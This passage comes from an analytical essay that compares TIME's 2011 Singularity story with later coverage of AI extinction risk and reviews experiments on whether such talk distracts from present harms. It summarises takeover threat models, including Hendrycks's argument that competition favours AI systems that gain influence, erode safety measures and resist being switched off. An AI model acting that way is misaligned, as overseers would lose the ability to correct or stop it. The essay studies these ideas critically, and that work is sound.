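This makes the 2014 discussion of superintelligence look like a fresh start. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* used surveys instead of Kurzweil's growth curves and emphasized danger over immortality, and prominent people endorsed it. On this view, the TIME cover had little influence on what came later and may even have made the subject harder to take seriously.

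David Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, gives a different history in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023). He argues that Kurzweil's 2005 forecast introduced intellectuals to the idea of the Singularity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, and other members of LessWrong then drew attention to its danger. Donoho believes their years of public discussion "prepared the way" for people to interpret the AI advances of the 2020s as the beginning of a Singularity, an interpretation he rejects.

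Donoho is persuasive about the order of events, since Kurzweil and Yudkowsky were both writing about superintelligence long before 2014. But he doesn't measure their influence, and he gives Kurzweil's date for the Singularity as around 2030 instead of 2045. He also attributes their success partly to a lack of equally widespread counterarguments. Horgan, Myers and Allen had all published criticism of Kurzweil by the end of 2011, although it may have reached fewer people.

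Fisher and Severini also doubt that Bostrom broke completely with Kurzweil's assumptions. They argue that Singularitarian ideas were common among AI researchers at the time of the surveys, so the experts' answers may have reintroduced those assumptions. About 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the people who conducted the surveys, and people who took the subject seriously were probably more likely to reply. This is a good reason to distrust the exact dates, but it doesn't show that the experts got their views from Kurzweil. They gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040, eleven years later than his date.

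The endorsements are better evidence of continuing interest in these ideas. Forbes reported in 2009 that Thiel had already given the Singularity Institute more than $100,000, and Horgan noted in 2010 that Gates had written blurbs for Kurzweil's books. At least two of the four 2014 endorsers had therefore encountered these ideas before either Time's cover or Bostrom's book.

Donoho may still be right about the wider public, which could have grown familiar with the idea through many books, films and articles. Given the magazine's circulation, TIME's cover story was probably one of the largest single contributions to that familiarity before 2014. But the story barely discussed the problem of control that made Bostrom's book important.

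## How its framing compares with later coverage of AI risk

Grossman gave the problem of control four sentences, but many later journalists and essayists made it their main subject. Later coverage also differs in who speaks, what they promise, what they fear, when they expect it, and whom they ask to act.

This section compares the 2011 story with five later pieces. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015) profiled Bostrom for The New Yorker the year after *Superintelligence* appeared. In March 2023, Time published an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky arguing that an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems asked for far too little. Time's cover story that June, which had the cover line "The End of Humanity," was by the director of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (Hendrycks, 2023), as the story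 was titled, explained how people could lose control of AI through ordinary competition.

In December 2025, Time named the "Architects of AI" its Person of the Year. Campbell (2025) wrote the main story, *The Architects of AI Are TIME's 2025 Person of the Year*, with Andrew Chow and Billy Perrigo. The most recent piece, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, is an opinion essay by Irving (2026), a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, who put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%.

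| Piece | Who speaks | Promise | Fear | When | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grossman in Time, 2011 | Kurzweil, other Singularitarians and one named critic | Endless life, merging with machines | Annihilation, briefly | 2045 | Readers, by taking the idea seriously |
| Khatchadourian, 2015 | Bostrom, his colleagues and skeptical researchers | An end to death, expanded minds, settling the universe | Extinction | No date | Humanity, through forethought |
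| Yudkowsky in Time, 2023 | Yudkowsky | A chance to survive | Death of everyone on Earth | Soon after anyone builds superhuman AI | Governments, by halting large training runs |
| Hendrycks, 2023 | Hendrycks | A chance to stay in command | Loss of control | No date | Governments, through regulation and safety funding |
| Campbell, 2025 | Company heads, investors, officials, users and grieving parents | Economic abundance | Lost jobs, harm to users, concentrated power | Already under way | Nobody directly |
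| Irving, 2026 | Irving | About even odds of survival | Death of everyone | The next two to ten years are decisive | "We," by pausing AI development now |

Genre explains part of the contrast. Yudkowsky, Hendrycks and Irving wrote opinion essays, so they naturally call for action. Grossman, Khatchadourian and Campbell wrote reported features, which changed less. All three describe spectacular promises, and neither Grossman nor Campbell tells governments what to do. Still, Time's editors chose to publish the advocates and to put extinction on the cover.

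Six prominent pieces, five of them from one magazine, also can't show what typical coverage was like. That would take a count across a large sample of AI news. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a 2023 study of UK headlines by Roe and Perkins for the observation that alarmist coverage often takes up existential risk. This suggests the theme was not peculiar to Time, but it doesn't show how common alarmist coverage was.

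### From immortality to extinction

When reporters began covering the risk of human extinction, they still wrote about immortality. Khatchadourian described Bostrom as arguably the leading transhumanist philosopher, who had once argued for medically engineered immortality in a fable about a kingdom terrorized by a dragon. The best future Bostrom imagined resembled Kurzweil's, with death overcome and humanity's descendants spread across the universe. But Khatchadourian opened with the danger and Bostrom's comparison of people to small children playing with a bomb.

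The 2023 essays left out immortality. Yudkowsky expected a superhuman AI to kill everyone, though not out of hatred. He argued that nobody knew how to make an AI care about people, and that one that didn't care would use the atoms in their bodies for something else. He added that the danger does not depend on whether the machine is conscious. Five of the letters Time printed in 2011, half the total, had argued that computers lack a mind, soul or feelings. If Yudkowsky is right, a reader could accept that argument and still have reason to worry.

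Grossman had joked that introducing a superior life-form into one's own biosphere was a "basic Darwinian error." Hendrycks developed a similar idea into a full argument. He imagines a chief executive who gives an AI assistant simple tasks, such as drafting emails. The assistant does well, so the executive lets it run the inbox, spend money and pursue open-ended goals with less and less supervision. Companies that hold back lose to their competitors, until AI systems run the economy and people discover too late that they have lost control.

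Hendrycks then applies three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and the fittest variants spread the most. He expects competition to favor AI systems that gain influence, even at the expense of safety measures, and those that people are less able or willing to switch off. He calls such behavior selfish but says it requires neither malice nor sentience.

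This account doesn't depend on a sudden intelligence explosion, which makes it easier to accept than Yudkowsky's. Its weak point is its assumption about what people will reward. Farmers have bred animals to be docile, and companies might likewise pay more for AI they can correct. Hendrycks thinks rivalry between companies and between nations will outweigh that preference, so he wants governments to step in. *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty* (Marshall, 2026) raised the same fear again in Time in December 2026, warning that machines could take over key decisions across society.

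Critics in 2011 had called Time gullible about immortality, and its 2023 cover line on AI drew a similar complaint. TheWrap's *Time Cover on AI Declaring ‘End of Humanity’ Slammed as Fake News* collected hostile replies from Twitter, including "Tech doomers at it again." The cover had framed the end of humanity as a question, "How Real is the Risk?" A handful of replies doesn't show how most readers reacted.

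### The return of optimism, and of alarm

The Person of the Year story is an exception to any simple shift from hope to fear. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told Campbell that AI would raise the world's annual output from $100 trillion to $500 trillion. Campbell also described a utopian vision in which everyone could "live like a king." The promise here is wealth rather than endless life, but it is about as sweeping as Kurzweil's.

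Campbell's treatment of extinction also resembles Grossman's. It takes up one paragraph near the end of a much longer article and a few sentences elsewhere. Campbell even uses the image of a rival species, comparing AI's progress to "an advanced species" about to colonize the earth. Kurzweil conceded in 2011 that some risk would always remain, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, similarly conceded in 2025 that people did not yet know enough about AI to quantify the risk.

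Campbell reported that warnings of human extinction had "mostly quieted" and that AI's leaders now treated the "doomers" as a punch line. Nine months later, the warnings were front-page news again. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic and had also worked at OpenAI, publicly accused both companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence. *Will AI kill us all* (Klainerman, 2026) reports that Coxon's posts received more than 170 million views within days and that Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development of the most advanced models.

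Perrigo, who had worked on the Person of the Year story, wrote Time's cover story the following week. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) promised a look inside "the industry's growing alarm." Other outlets were blunter. *How AI Could Kill Us All* (Klare, 2026), in The Nation, mapped "the pathways to human extinction." *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026), from Scripps News, reported that people in the industry thought it could happen within the decade.

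The press also continued to publish optimists. In *The death of humanity*, published in Fortune, Messer (2026) dismissed the extinction story and promised "the most magical age in human history." The framing of AI in these pieces changed with events, so a comparison ending in December 2025 would have reached a different conclusion from one ending in October 2026.

### From a prophet to company heads

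Kurzweil was an inventor and a forecaster, but the 2045 forecast did not depend on any company he ran. The people in Campbell's story were building the technology or paying for it. When Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, says machines will be 10,000 times as smart as people in a decade, he is predicting something he has spent billions of dollars to bring about. Such people know more about the technology than most outsiders, but they profit when others believe them.

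In May 2023, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic also joined hundreds of researchers in signing a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gave reporters prominent names to cite but didn't explain the danger. CJR's *Q&A* (2023), an interview on covering AI as an existential story, noted that it ran to only 22 words because the signatories didn't necessarily agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it.

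Despite these changes, later coverage still focused on personalities. Grossman described Kurzweil's 200 daily pills and his hope of bringing back his dead father. Khatchadourian described Bostrom's vegetable smoothies and nicotine gum, and counted fourteen lamps in his office. Campbell opened with an exhausted Huang putting on his black leather jacket. Even Yudkowsky, arguing for an international ban, quoted an email from his partner about a girl named Nina losing a tooth, and wrote of the fear that she would not get to grow up.

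In 2025, Time explicitly chose people over technology, naming the individuals who "imagined, designed, and built AI." Fortune's *Time names the Architects of AI* (2025) pointed out that the magazine could have chosen the technology itself, as it had in 1982, when it picked the personal computer over Steve Jobs.

Focusing on a person makes an abstract subject easier to follow, but readers may then judge the argument by that person's character. Aaron Saenz of Singularity Hub worried about this in 2011. Profiles of Coxon also focused on who he was. *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026) traced his concern to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which he had come across at school, and so gives an example of the book's influence on one reader.

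Critics now ask about money as well as character. *The Anti-AI Movement Just Got a TIME Cover* (Bolt, 2026), published on the conservative site Townhall, accused the magazine of hiding funding ties behind its September cover. Time also has commercial ties to the AI industry. Campbell's article disclosed that OpenAI had a licensing agreement with the magazine and that Salesforce, whose chief executive owns Time, had invested in Anthropic. Such ties are a reason to check a story's claims carefully, but they don't show whether AI is dangerous.

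### The Singularity in the present tense

Neither Hendrycks's essay nor Yudkowsky's uses the word "Singularity," although Yudkowsky had helped found an institute named after it. The word returned in 2025 among the people running AI companies. Klainerman, a mathematician, quotes Elon Musk's statement of February 23: "We are on the event horizon of the singularity." In June, Sam Altman of OpenAI went further: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started."

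An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can escape, so both men were claiming that the world was at or past a point of no return. Kurzweil had tried to calculate when the Singularity would happen. Altman used the same vocabulary for something he said was already happening, and his claim is much harder to test because he named no measurement that would prove him wrong.

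Klainerman rejects the claim. He accepts that some AI systems can improve parts of their own learning machinery, but says they do so under human direction. A true intelligence explosion would need a system that kept improving itself without continuing human help. He compares building such a system to making a living cell from simple chemicals, where researchers can produce many of the components but can't yet get them to sustain one another.

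The distinction is useful, because Campbell reported that Anthropic's Claude was already writing up to 90% of its own code while engineers used it to build the next version, which is only part of the loop Good described in 1965. The comparison with biology is less convincing, because nobody has built a living cell from scratch, whereas engineers can already copy, run and modify an AI system as often as they like.

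### From a distant date to a demand

A reader who believed the forecast in TIME's 2011 story had 34 years to wait, whereas Irving wrote that people's actions over the next two to ten years would determine whether humanity survived. He did not claim that his 50% estimate was precise. It reflected researchers' continuing disagreement about the most basic questions, which he expected to last until it was too late to change course. Someone equally unsure could pick a different number, but the case for caution holds at probabilities well below 50%.

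The shorter timescale made policy more prominent. The only policy Grossman discussed was a ban, which he let Kurzweil dismiss as totalitarian and likely to drive research underground. Twelve years later, Yudkowsky demanded almost exactly such a ban in the same magazine, calling for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs with no exception for governments or militaries. Under his proposal, countries would track every specialized AI chip sold, cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as algorithms became more efficient.

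This plan partly answers Kurzweil's objection. Training the most powerful models takes huge numbers of chips in large data centers, which are harder to hide than a small laboratory. But Yudkowsky also confirmed how much force a ban might need, since he wanted countries to be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. The cap would also have to fall as training became more efficient, or smaller, less visible projects could eventually do the same work.

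Hendrycks asked for less. He wanted AI regulated before an accident instead of after one, and public funding for safety research, because companies have little commercial reason to fund enough of it. He noted that corporate investment in AI had grown from $12.7 billion in 2015 to $93.5 billion in 2021.

By September 2026, calls for action on AI risk were themselves news. The Week's digest of Grossman's article had reduced the danger to a "Terminator-style twist," but the magazine's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown* (2026) treated it as a matter for legislators. The film was still a point of comparison, though. In CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*, Coxon said the development of AI "doesn't look that different" from *The Terminator*. In Fortune's *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, Forlini (2026)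 complained that Coxon had not said what anyone should do about the danger.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Two of Grossman's critics had complained in 2011 that the Singularity drew attention away from present problems. This complaint became more prominent as the warnings did. Khatchadourian found prominent AI researchers who considered Bostrom's views a distraction from the technology's near-term benefits and moral dilemmas. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 Nature editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept, Lennard (2026) argued that a choice between apocalypse and redemption leads people to ignore data centers and AI weapons while executives get rich.

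Hoes and Gilardi tested part of this charge in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about existential risks from AI. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

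Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they corrected their results for the number of tests. If the charge were right, people who read about extinction should have become less concerned about immediate harms:

- **Existential risk.** The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third.
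- **Capability for immediate harm.** These ratings rose too, by 0.18 points in the first experiment. The rise of 0.12 in the third was not statistically significant after correction.
- **Impact of immediate harm.** In the second experiment, this rating fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after correction. The third experiment found a change of +0.11, too small to distinguish from zero.

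Of these results, only the fall in the second experiment supports the charge, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. Hoes and Gilardi concluded that they had no consistent evidence of distraction. Their results are good evidence against the simple version of the charge, that reading about extinction makes a person care less about bias or misinformation.

But reading five headlines in one sitting is not the same as following months of coverage, and a rating scale lets people call every problem serious. Editors have limited space and governments have limited budgets, so they have to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, similarly argues that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Lennard's complaint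 is mostly about those three things.

Participants in the third experiment considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, but thought the impact of both would be about equally large. Campbell reported in 2025 that several polls had found that Americans were worried about AI and would prefer safer development even if it was slower. In a Pew Research Center survey that September, Americans expected AI to worsen people's abilities to think creatively and form meaningful relationships. The press may have contributed to these views, but by then many people had also used AI themselves.
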